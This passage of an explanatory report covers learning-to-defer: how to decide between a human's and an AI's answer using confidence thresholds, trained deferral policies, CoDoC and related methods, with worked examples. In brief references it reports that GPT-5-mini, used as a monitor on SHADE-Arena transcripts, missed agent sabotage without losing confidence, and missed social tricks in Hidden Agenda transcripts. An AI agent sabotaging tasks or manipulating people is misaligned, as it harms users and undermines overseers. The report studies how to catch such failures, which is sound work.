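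Pairing the AI with experts narrows the gap again, as it did with the senior clinicians, but the rule can add little when both are right 97% of the time. It can help more on tasks where the AI still makes many mistakes that people can catch. This was true of GPT-5-mini on SHADE-Arena, where people were right on about half of the transcripts the model got wrong. GPT-5-mini's confidence did not fall when it missed sabotage, so an organisation would need to check whether a newer model's does before using the rule on similar work.

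## How does a trained deferral policy decide?

A trained deferral policy uses the human's answer when it estimates that the human is more likely than the AI to be right about the case. Let x stand for everything the system can observe about a case, such as the scan and the patient's record. The optimal rule is to use the human's answer if

P(human is right | x) > P(AI is right | x)

and the AI's answer otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other way of assigning cases on the basis of x makes fewer mistakes. If the human's time has a cost, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the left side must exceed the right by more than that cost. For example, a department might accept one extra mistake to save 50 readings. It should then give a radiologist only the scans on which she is more than 2 percentage points likelier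 to be right.

A deferral policy estimates the human's accuracy from the case itself, whereas the higher-confidence rule uses the human's reported confidence. Suppose a radiologist has correctly read 92% of X-rays of standing patients and 75% of X-rays of patients lying in bed, while the AI has correctly read 85% of each kind. The policy gives her the X-rays of standing patients and gives the AI the others, which she then doesn't have to read.

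### One threshold on the AI's confidence

The simplest policy, one of those tried with GPT-5-mini, uses the human's answer whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", shows that this kind of policy treats the human as equally reliable on every case. If a radiologist is correct on 80% of scans of every kind and the AI is calibrated, the threshold should be 80%. Setting the threshold takes enough graded cases to recalibrate the AI and estimate a single accuracy figure for the human.

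An organisation can also learn the threshold while the system is running. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model whose confidence is the number of repeated answers that agree. The system gets feedback on the model's answers only in cases it sends to an expert. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those cases and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, so it consults experts often at first.

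The threshold also changes with the experts' workload. In their model, where experts are always right, the system should defer when the AI's accuracy is below

1 − (cost of sending the experts one more case) / (cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer costs $100 and an expert review costs $10, the threshold is 90%. If a long queue raises the full cost of one more review to $30, the threshold falls to 70%.

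### When one threshold is enough

A threshold on the AI's confidence works well if the human's advantage over the AI is largest in the cases where the AI is least accurate. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a version of this for two AI models used in sequence. A threshold on the first model's confidence is optimal when ranking cases by the first model's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by its accuracy minus the second model's. The same reasoning applies when a person takes the second model's place.

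Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of three kinds of scan, and the AI is calibrated on each.

| Kind of scan | AI right | Radiologist right | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
| Blurred | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Unusual angle | 80% | 95% | −15 points |

The best policy gives the radiologist only the scans from an unusual angle and reaches 83.3% accuracy. A threshold on the AI's confidence can't do this because the AI is even less confident about blurred scans, so any threshold high enough to send her the unusual angles also sends her the blurred scans. The best threshold reaches 80% accuracy, not much better than the 78.3% that the radiologist or the AI achieves alone. GPT-5-mini's threshold had a similar problem.

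Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which a single threshold fails:

- **The second party is a specialist.** In one of their tests, the second model had trained mainly on pictures of dogs. A threshold sent it any picture the first model found difficult, including many that weren't of dogs.
- **Some of the recorded answers are wrong.** If the labels for some categories are random, neither model can do better than chance on them. The first model has low confidence there, so the threshold wastes the second model's time.
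- **The cases have changed.** In their test, some categories were rare in training but common in use. The larger second model coped better with them, which the first model's confidence didn't reflect.

The proposed remedy is a small network that takes all of the first model's probabilities as input, rather than just the highest, and predicts when the first model will be wrong and the second right. It did better than a threshold in all three situations. It helps little when the second party's mistakes are unpredictable, because its best guess is then that the second party is equally accurate on every case, which leads back to a single threshold. It can also overfit, learning chance patterns in the training cases that don't recur in new ones. This happened when the second model had been trained on a few more pictures of other things, which made its strengths harder to predict.

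### Two thresholds

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a policy for a yes-or-no question needs two thresholds on the AI's probability of "yes". The AI answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the higher, and the human decides the cases in between. Madras and colleagues fit both thresholds after training an ordinary classifier, so an organisation can add them to an AI it can't retrain.

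Suppose a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. A radiologist misses 10% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, whatever the AI's score. If the AI gives a calibrated probability p that a patient has cancer, the expected harm is:

- 10p if the AI clears the patient
- 1 − p if the AI flags the patient
- 0.1 + 0.9p if the radiologist decides

Clearing the patient is best when p is below about 1.1%, and flagging is best when p is above about 47%. The radiologist should decide the cases in between. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the thresholds would be 10% and 90%, which is the same as one threshold of 90% on the AI's confidence.

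This policy needs the human's error rates for sick and healthy patients separately, and the first of these is slow to measure in screening.

### Predicting when the human will be wrong

A more flexible policy adds a second model, which predicts the human's accuracy on each case. Madras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with melanoma. An AI may be poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty.

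In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) built a trained deferral policy for photographs of the retina. One model estimates the algorithm's chance of error on each image and another estimates the doctors'. The policy ranks images by the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's and gives the top-ranked images to the algorithm.

The calculation also includes the time doctors save when the algorithm takes some of the images. If doctors have time for 100 readings of 100 images and the algorithm takes 60 of the images, the other 40 can have an average of 2.5 readings each. Several readings are usually more accurate than one, so a policy based on the accuracy of a single reading would give the doctors too few images.

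Each training example must include the case, the right answer and the human's own answer. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, note that such data is expensive because the right answer has to come from someone other than the human being modeled. For an X-ray, it might come from three other radiologists. A good radiologist also makes few mistakes. If she is right 95% of the time, 1,000 graded cases include only about 50 from which the policy can learn where she goes wrong.

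There are several ways to train a deferral policy with fewer human answers. Mozannar and Sontag train a model on the cases that have human answers, then use it to predict whether the human would have been right on the rest. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues choose which cases to show the human so that each answer is as informative as possible. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. But a policy trained on pooled answers predicts the accuracy of a typical radiologist, and the one on duty may be more or less accurate.

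Even one person's accuracy changes over a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues give the policy a record of whether the human's recent answers were right, so it can send her fewer cases when she is doing badly. In use, this record covers only the cases she was given, and somebody has to check her answers soon enough for the record to be useful.

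### Training the AI and the policy together

In the methods described so far, the AI stays fixed while the policy learns when to use it. Madras and colleagues instead trained the AI and the policy together to make the final decisions as accurate as possible, whether the human or the AI makes them. This lets the AI concentrate on cases where the human is weak.

Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of scan, and the AI is too simple to do very well on both.

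| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95% | 70% |
| AI trained on its own | 80% | 80% |
| AI trained with the policy | 60% | 95% |

The best policy gives the first kind of scan to the radiologist and the second to the AI. Training the AI alongside the policy, rather than on its own, raises the accuracy of the decisions from 87.5% to 95%, although it lowers the AI's own accuracy from 80% to 77.5%. The hospital would also depend more on the radiologist, because this AI would be a poor substitute if she were away.

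Joint training has this advantage only when the AI is too simple or has too little data. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible classifier is the same with or without a human to share the work. Joint training also requires access to the AI's training, which an organisation that rents a language model usually doesn't have.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the system is doing. The obvious loss, the number of wrong final decisions, works poorly for neural networks because they learn through many tiny adjustments. Most of these don't change any decision, so the number of mistakes stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments are improvements.

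Finding a good AI and deferral policy is hard even when both are simple. Mozannar and colleagues consider an AI and a policy that each divide the cases with a single straight boundary. They prove that even when some such pair makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe. An exact search is still possible for problems of moderate size.

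Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly and stands in for the number of mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each case, the model divides 100% among the ordinary answers and "defer". The loss is

−log(share for the right answer) − log(share for "defer")

with the second term included only if the human was right. Training thus increases the share for the right answer on every case, and the share for "defer" on cases the human gets right.

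A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For this loss, the best share for each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the human's chance of being right. The best share for "defer" is q / (1 + q). Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of being malignant and a 30% chance of being benign, and the radiologist is right about 80% of such scans. The shares are then:

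| Option | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.7 / 1.8 | 39% |
| Benign | 0.3 / 1.8 | 17% |
| Defer | 0.8 / 1.8 | 44% |

"Defer" has the largest share because 80% is more than 70%. All three numbers are divided by 1.8, so their order is always the same as in the optimal rule.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that Madras and colleagues' loss, extended to questions with several options, isn't consistent. In one image test, a policy trained with this loss learned never to defer. The AI's loss on the training images fell towards zero as it memorised them, while the human's stayed the same, so the AI always looked like the better choice.

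Consistency guarantees little when the model isn't flexible enough to represent the optimal rule. Mozannar and colleagues built a simple problem that a pair of straight boundaries could solve perfectly, and every earlier method they tested failed to find a good pair. They propose a loss with a different guarantee, called realizable consistency. If some pair of the kind being trained makes no mistakes, minimising the loss produces such a pair. Their hardness result implies that finding this minimum is sometimes impractical.

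### What the policy has to know

A deferral policy doesn't change how well calibrated the human or the AI is, because whichever one gets the case answers it as they would have without the policy. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the difficulty is instead in the part of the policy that chooses between them, which has to identify the cases each handles better.

Suppose a radiologist reads 90% of one half of the scans correctly and 50% of the other half, while the AI reads 75% of each half correctly. A policy that estimates her accuracy at 70% on every scan is calibrated in a weak sense, since 70% is her overall accuracy. But it always chooses the AI, so it is right 75% of the time. A policy that could distinguish the two halves would be right 82.5% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated policy makes the fewest possible mistakes if and only if it can separate the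 cases where the human is better from the rest, even if it can't estimate how much better the human is.

They recommend giving the policy the AI's output as well as the case, so that it doesn't have to learn from the case alone where the AI performs well. Madras and colleagues did this, but most later systems use only the case.

The more specialised the human's knowledge, the more information the policy needs. To predict exactly which rare diseases a doctor will recognise, a policy might need almost as much information about those diseases as she has, and it might then be able to make the diagnosis without her.

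### Information the system never sees

Training can't make up for information that is missing from x. Suppose 100 scans look alike to the system and the AI is right about 80% of them. The radiologist has met some of the patients and knows something useful about half of them that isn't in the record.

| | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 patients she knows something useful about | 95% | 80% |
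| 50 other patients | 55% | 80% |
| All 100 | 75% | 80% |

The policy can't distinguish the two groups, so it compares the radiologist's 75% with the AI's 80% and gives all 100 scans to the AI. Giving the first group to the radiologist and the second to the AI would lead to correct decisions 87.5% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes which party is more likely to be right.

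The radiologist forms her confidence after using her own information, so her reported confidence can reflect facts the system doesn't have. If she reports 95% for the first group and 55% for the second, and the AI reports 80% throughout, the higher-confidence rule reaches the full 87.5%. But she has to read all 100 scans, whereas under the deferral policy she would read none. If she reported 75% every time, the rule would always choose the AI, just as the deferral policy does.

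An organisation can check whether its staff have such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether human judgments still predict outcomes among cases with the same recorded information. For example, if doctors admit only one of two patients with identical records, the test checks whether that patient is more likely to turn out to need hospital care. The paper applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut and found that doctors' decisions contained information that a standard screening tool lacked.

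Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this idea into a prediction method. They group cases that look the same to the algorithm and use the human's judgment within the groups where it helps. Like the higher-confidence rule, their method needs the human to judge the case first.

A deferral policy can also waste information by using an answer unchanged. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. If it is always exactly 3 degrees too high and the AI is typically off by 2, an ordinary policy never uses the weather model, even though subtracting 3 degrees would make its forecasts perfect. Their policy learns such corrections for numerical predictions and takes them into account when deciding whether an answer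 is worth requesting.

### Using the case and both confidences

A policy could use everything at once: the case, both answers and both confidences. When the two parties disagree on a question with two options, the policy would choose the human's answer if

P(human is right | x, both answers, both confidences) > 50%

Unlike the calibrated comparison, this policy could learn that a radiologist's 80% confidence is less reliable on blurred scans, or that a dermatologist is usually wrong when a strong classifier disagrees with her. It could also learn what each combination of reports means, which was not known in the 35-patient example.

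The main obstacle is getting enough data. Suppose the human and the AI each have three levels of confidence and there are four kinds of case, which makes 36 combinations. With 50 past disagreements for each combination, the organisation would need 1,800 disagreements, and the estimated accuracies would still have standard errors of up to 7 percentage points. If the human and the AI disagree on 20% of cases, both would have to judge 9,000 cases to produce that many disagreements.

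If its assumptions are roughly right, a statistical model can work with less data by estimating a few general quantities instead of a separate accuracy for every combination. One of the methods in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does this with a version of Steyvers and colleagues' model of correlated scores.

Ruling out implausible policies also reduces the data needed. Suppose each party gives a low, medium or high probability of disease. With two possible decisions for each of the nine combinations, there are 512 possible policies. A policy is implausible if a higher probability from either party can change the decision from "disease" to "healthy". Excluding such policies leaves only 20.

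*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) proves that one of these 20 is optimal if the two parties' reports are aligned. Roughly, this means that when one party's report stays the same, a higher probability from the other never goes with a lower chance of disease. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that perfect alignment allows more efficient learning of the optimal policy. The 35-patient example isn't aligned, since patients with two low reports were more often sick than patients with one low and one high. An organisation should check for such reversals before relying on alignment.

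This policy needs the human's confidence in every case, so it saves no labour by itself. An organisation could save some by first using an ordinary deferral policy to let the AI decide the cases where the human is unlikely to help. The human would then judge the rest without seeing the AI's answers, and the confidence-based policy would settle any disagreements.

The human should also judge a random sample, perhaps 5%, of the cases left to the AI. Otherwise the organisation would have no new record of how she does on those cases, and couldn't tell if the first stage had stopped sending her cases on which she would have corrected the AI.

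## Do trained policies do better than the fixed rule?

Trained policies have beaten both the human and the AI in several tests. But researchers have rarely run the higher-confidence rule on the same cases, so there is very little evidence about whether training helps more than comparing confidence.

The GPT-5-mini test is the closest to a direct comparison. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports, without giving a figure, that the calibrated comparison did better than fitted thresholds for people's majority answers on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. The calibrated comparison had an advantage, though, because the researchers had already selected the questions on which the AI was unsure, which is what a threshold is for. In the robot task, the rule also beat a bandit that learned whom to follow, but the bandit used no information about the individual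 case.

A convincing comparison would need many cases. Suppose the rule and a trained policy give different final answers in 5% of cases, and the policy is right in 60% of those. The policy is then 1 percentage point more accurate overall. With about 100 such disagreements, 60% is two standard errors above 50%, so the study would need about 2,000 cases, each with the correct answer and both parties' answers and confidence. Studies of deferral often collect people's answers without their confidence, so the rule can't be tested on their data.

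### CoDoC and medical images

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023, learns when to accept an AI's reading of a medical image and when to use a clinician's. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs only three things for each past case: the AI's score from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is), the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't use the image or change the AI, so hospitals can add it to commercial products they can't inspect or retrain.

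CoDoC uses these records to estimate how much more accurate the AI is than the clinicians at each score. The AI is usually more accurate at very low and very high scores, and the clinicians in between. The resulting policy is much like the two-threshold policy described earlier, with the thresholds fitted to the clinicians' actual decisions.

On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC would have wrongly recalled 25% fewer healthy women than double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles their disagreements. It would have missed the same share of cancers. It would also have cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by about two-thirds, whereas the higher-confidence rule can't reduce that number at all.

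CoDoC helped more with some AI systems than with others. For chest X-rays used to decide who needs a tuberculosis test, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial systems.

Dvijotham and Cemgil say that training typically takes a few hundred examples. But at the Swiss screening programme's rate of about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, 400 consecutive mammograms would include only about two cancers, far too few to learn how often clinicians miss cancer at each score. A hospital would have to add known cancers from older records and then adjust for the extra cases.

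All of these results come from historical data, and no clinician used CoDoC in a clinic. A clinician who receives only the images that are difficult for the AI may read them differently from one who sees a normal mixture, for example by becoming more suspicious and recalling more healthy women. Historical data can't show whether this would happen, so the 25% figure is a reason to run a prospective trial, not an estimate of what a hospital would gain.

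### A threshold for checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* tested a single threshold on a harder task. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers to users and asked people and an AI whether each sentence was accurate. The AI searched the web and answered each question up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. Each sentence also got five or six ratings from people working without the AI.

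When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the combined method used the people's majority answer. This applied to 280 sentences.

| Method | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences given to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People's majority answer | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Threshold, people working unaided | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Threshold, people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The threshold worked because accuracy on the 280 hard sentences fell by 27 points for the AI but only 9 for people.

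The researchers chose 62% because it was among the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the method would probably score a little below 89.3% on new ones, as they acknowledge. The bias may be small, since they fitted only one number and a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI. But a single threshold gained only 0.3 points in the later GPT-5-mini test, where thresholds were fitted on one set of questions and scored on another. People were also 19 points behind the AI in that test, compared with 7 points here.

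To set the threshold, the organisation has to know how accurate people are on the cases where the AI is unsure. Relying on their overall accuracy would have set it too high. The people were right about 81% of the time overall, and the AI was fairly well calibrated, so an obvious choice would have been to use their answer whenever the AI's confidence was below 81%. But their answers helped only in a range below that level.

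### Helping the people who get the hard cases

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the AI's output. Showing them search results and quotations from sources raised the average person's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

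A threshold policy can give people this kind of help without losing anything, because it has already decided not to use the AI's answer. The higher-confidence rule, by contrast, requires the person's answer before she sees anything from the AI.

To get the 91.3% figure, the researchers collected more ratings from people who could see the evidence. They let people from the earlier rounds take part again, so some of the 2-point improvement over unaided people may come from practice.

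People later improved with practice. In a final round, unaided people from the same pool were individually right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. With the threshold still at 62%, the combination reached 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped these people, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A form of help chosen after the second round would therefore have been useless by the last one.

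### Weighing both answers

A policy can also use both answers in every case. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. For a choice between A and B, it calculates

log-odds of A = b₀ + b_H × x_H + b_M × x_M

Here x_H is the human's confidence, positive if she chose A and negative if she chose B, and x_M is the machine's confidence, signed the same way. The weights b_H and b_M come from past cases, and b₀ allows for one option being more common.

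Suppose b₀ is zero, the human's weight is 1 and the AI's is 2. If a radiologist says "benign" with a confidence of 0.9 and the AI says "malignant" with a confidence of 0.6, the log-odds of malignancy are −(1 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.6) = 0.3, a probability of 57%. The decision is therefore "malignant", whereas the higher-confidence rule would have chosen "benign".

If the two weights were equal and b₀ were zero, the regression would always give the more confident party's answer. The fixed rule is therefore a special case of this method, with the weights assumed instead of fitted. Fitting the weights provides a way to convert between the two confidence scales, and it works even when the scales have nothing in common, as in the paper's neuroscience task.

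That task used 100 pairs of abstracts from a neuroscience journal. The aim was to pick the genuine abstract in each pair over a version with altered results. The machines were three Llama 2 language models, and each model's confidence was the difference in how predictable the two versions were to it. The human judgements came from 171 neuroscientists, who rated their confidence with a slider. Judging by counts in the paper, the neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time, and their confidence, when grouped into three levels, had an AUROC of only 0.59.

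Even so, adding a neuroscientist improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. When the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, the improvement was no longer reliable. For a pair, this fits Nitzan and Paroush's result that two votes without confidence can't be more accurate than the better member alone.

In the image task, which used Steyvers and colleagues' distorted photographs, adding a person to one or two classifiers also improved accuracy every time on the noisiest images. But in this task the human-machine teams did just as well without using confidence. With 16 categories, the regression may have learned which categories each team member tended to confuse, which doesn't require confidence data.

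More complicated versions of the method did no better on the neuroscience task. The simple version took seconds to fit on a desktop computer, while the researchers' adaptation of Steyvers and colleagues' model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

The researchers tested each abstract with weights fitted on the other 99, which avoided the fact-checking study's problem of choosing and testing on the same cases. But the weights were still fitted to the same group of neuroscientists and the same models. The researchers deliberately left out stronger models, because a far better model leaves a human little to add. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

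### When the person or the AI changes

A fitted policy is specific to the people and the AI it was fitted to. Suppose a calibrated AI reports 90% confidence on half of its questions and 60% on the rest. An organisation fits a threshold of 75% because the person working with the AI is right 75% of the time. If somebody else takes over from that person, the threshold is still based on the first person's accuracy.

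| Person on duty | Her reported confidence | Her accuracy | Higher-confidence rule | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original person | 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Novice who knows her limits | 55% | 55% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Specialist | 95% | 95% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Overconfident novice | 95% | 55% | 55% | 72.5% |

The fixed rule adjusts immediately to a new person who knows how accurate she is. The threshold stays the same for everyone, so it does slightly worse than the rule with the specialist but much better with the overconfident novice.

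Neither method corrects for an AI that becomes less accurate while staying just as confident. In the earlier scanner example, accuracy with a 75% threshold would have fallen from 82.5% to 70%, as it did with the higher-confidence rule. Dvijotham and Cemgil report that CoDoC helped across different populations, equipment and diseases. This shows that the method can work in many places, but a policy fitted in one hospital could still fail in another.

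Refitting the policy is easier after a change of AI than after a change of staff. If a hospital has kept its images, outcomes and independent human readings, it can run the new AI on the old images and refit the policy within days. When the staff change, it has to collect new readings.

Some newer methods are designed to be less fragile. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that leaves the AI unchanged and lets an organisation change the share of cases deferred without retraining. It performed competitively with common alternatives and held up better when the researchers corrupted the datasets in various ways.

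People's accuracy also changes during a single session. Mou and colleagues simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell as it did for three real annotators labelling images. They compared an ordinary deferral policy with one that also learned how accuracy changed over the session and received feedback on recent answers.

| Annotator | Ordinary policy | Policy that tracks changes | Same policy without feedback |
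|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from learning the usual pattern, such as a drop in accuracy late in the session. Feedback helped more when the person departed from that pattern, but it added only about 0.6 points for the first annotator with the largest drop tested. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although each annotator had only 200 answers and the third's gain could have been due to chance.

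The same approach raised the average AUROC of the combined decisions on chest X-rays from 0.79 to 0.84. That test used a simulated radiologist, and the researchers exaggerated its fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. The result supports the idea but doesn't show how much a real department would gain.

The higher-confidence rule might handle fatigue without any records. If a tired radiologist becomes less confident as she becomes less accurate, the rule will choose the AI's answer more often, but it won't make this adjustment if she doesn't notice that she is making more mistakes.

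### Updating a policy while it is in use

Online learning, in which a policy keeps adjusting as cases arrive, might help with these changes, but it is difficult because the policy's own choices determine what it can learn from.

The cautious algorithm that Saketos and colleagues designed gets feedback only on the cases it sends to experts. Once it has enough evidence that the language model is accurate at a certain confidence level, it accepts the model's answers at that level and gets no more feedback on them. The proof that the algorithm learns efficiently assumes that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. If an update made the model worse, the algorithm could keep accepting the model's answers indefinitely.

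Random checks would catch a fall in accuracy, but slowly. Suppose accuracy at a trusted level falls from 95% to 90%. It would take about 150 checked answers to put the new figure two standard errors below the old one. If the organisation checks 5% of accepted answers, it will have accepted about 3,000 by the time it has checked 150.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the available experts and their reliability to change from one case to the next. The system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, so it occasionally consults a random expert or gives a random answer to keep learning about the alternatives. A hospital couldn't give patients random diagnoses, but it could sometimes choose at random between the human's answer and the AI's.

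Learning this way takes many cases. Dang and colleagues prove that their system's total excess loss, compared with the best single policy of the kind it can learn, grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The upper bound on average excess loss per case therefore shrinks in proportion to the cube root of T, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, or about four times as many under more favourable conditions.

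A policy that uses human and AI confidence together needs more cases to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* shows that, in the worst case, the number of cases needed to reach a given average loss grows in proportion to the number of combinations of human and AI confidence. With three human levels and ten AI levels, there are 30 combinations. If human and AI confidence are perfectly aligned, the policy needs only one threshold on the AI's probability for each of the three human levels. The number of cases needed then no longer depends on the number of AI levels, so it could fall roughly tenfold. In data from two experiments with people, assuming alignment could speed up learning even when the alignment was imperfect. But this analysis assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes known in every case, which is often untrue in screening.

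### When a simple threshold is enough

The raw higher-confidence rule needs no graded cases, while every alternative needs enough benefit to justify the effort of collecting them. The table uses examples from this section and earlier ones to show the scale of the data involved. These amounts aren't minimum requirements.

| Method | What the organisation has to estimate | Example of the data |
|---|---|---|
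| Raw higher-confidence rule | Nothing | None |
| Calibrated comparison | Each party's accuracy at each confidence level | 200 graded cases |
| CoDoC | The AI's advantage over clinicians at each score | A few hundred selected cases |
| Confidence-weighted regression | One weight for each party and a constant | 503 human judgements of 100 abstracts |
| Separate choice for 36 combinations of case type and confidence | 36 accuracies | 9,000 cases, of which 1,800 are disagreements |

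Setting a single threshold can take less labeling than it seems, because only the AI's low-confidence cases need human answers and grading, and the AI's confidence identifies those cases before the correct answers are known. In the fact-checking study, people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. Roughly 150 graded sentences of this kind would have been enough to put a gap of that size two standard errors from zero, although each would still have needed several human ratings.

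A threshold is worth trying only if the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *System Switch* (2026) tested nine fast AI models that could pass decisions to a slower reasoning model. Models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers better, as measured by AUROC, gained more from passing on their least confident decisions instead of random ones (rank correlation 0.87). For the two most accurate fast models, using confidence to choose which decisions to pass on was no better than choosing at random.

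When the AI's confidence is informative, a more elaborate policy may do little better than a simple one. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared two rules for deciding which of a small language model's answers to pass to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. One rule passed on the least confident answers, and the other was learned from separate cases. On 1,218 test prompts, the paper detected no difference in accuracy, and the learned rule's advantage was at most 0.4 percentage points at any of the four deferral rates tested. There were too few prompts on which only one model was right for the learned rule to gain much. Both parties were AI models, so this is indirect evidence about people, but the same shortage arises whenever a human rarely corrects the AI.

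A confidence threshold isn't enough when the AI is confidently wrong and people can correct it. In the Hidden Agenda transcripts, people noticed social tricks that GPT-5-mini missed, and the AI's confidence didn't indicate these errors. An organisation that knows of a category of cases like this could send them to people regardless of the AI's confidence. To justify that exception, it would need enough graded cases from the category to show that people do better on them, but far fewer than it would need to train a policy on everything it knows about each case.
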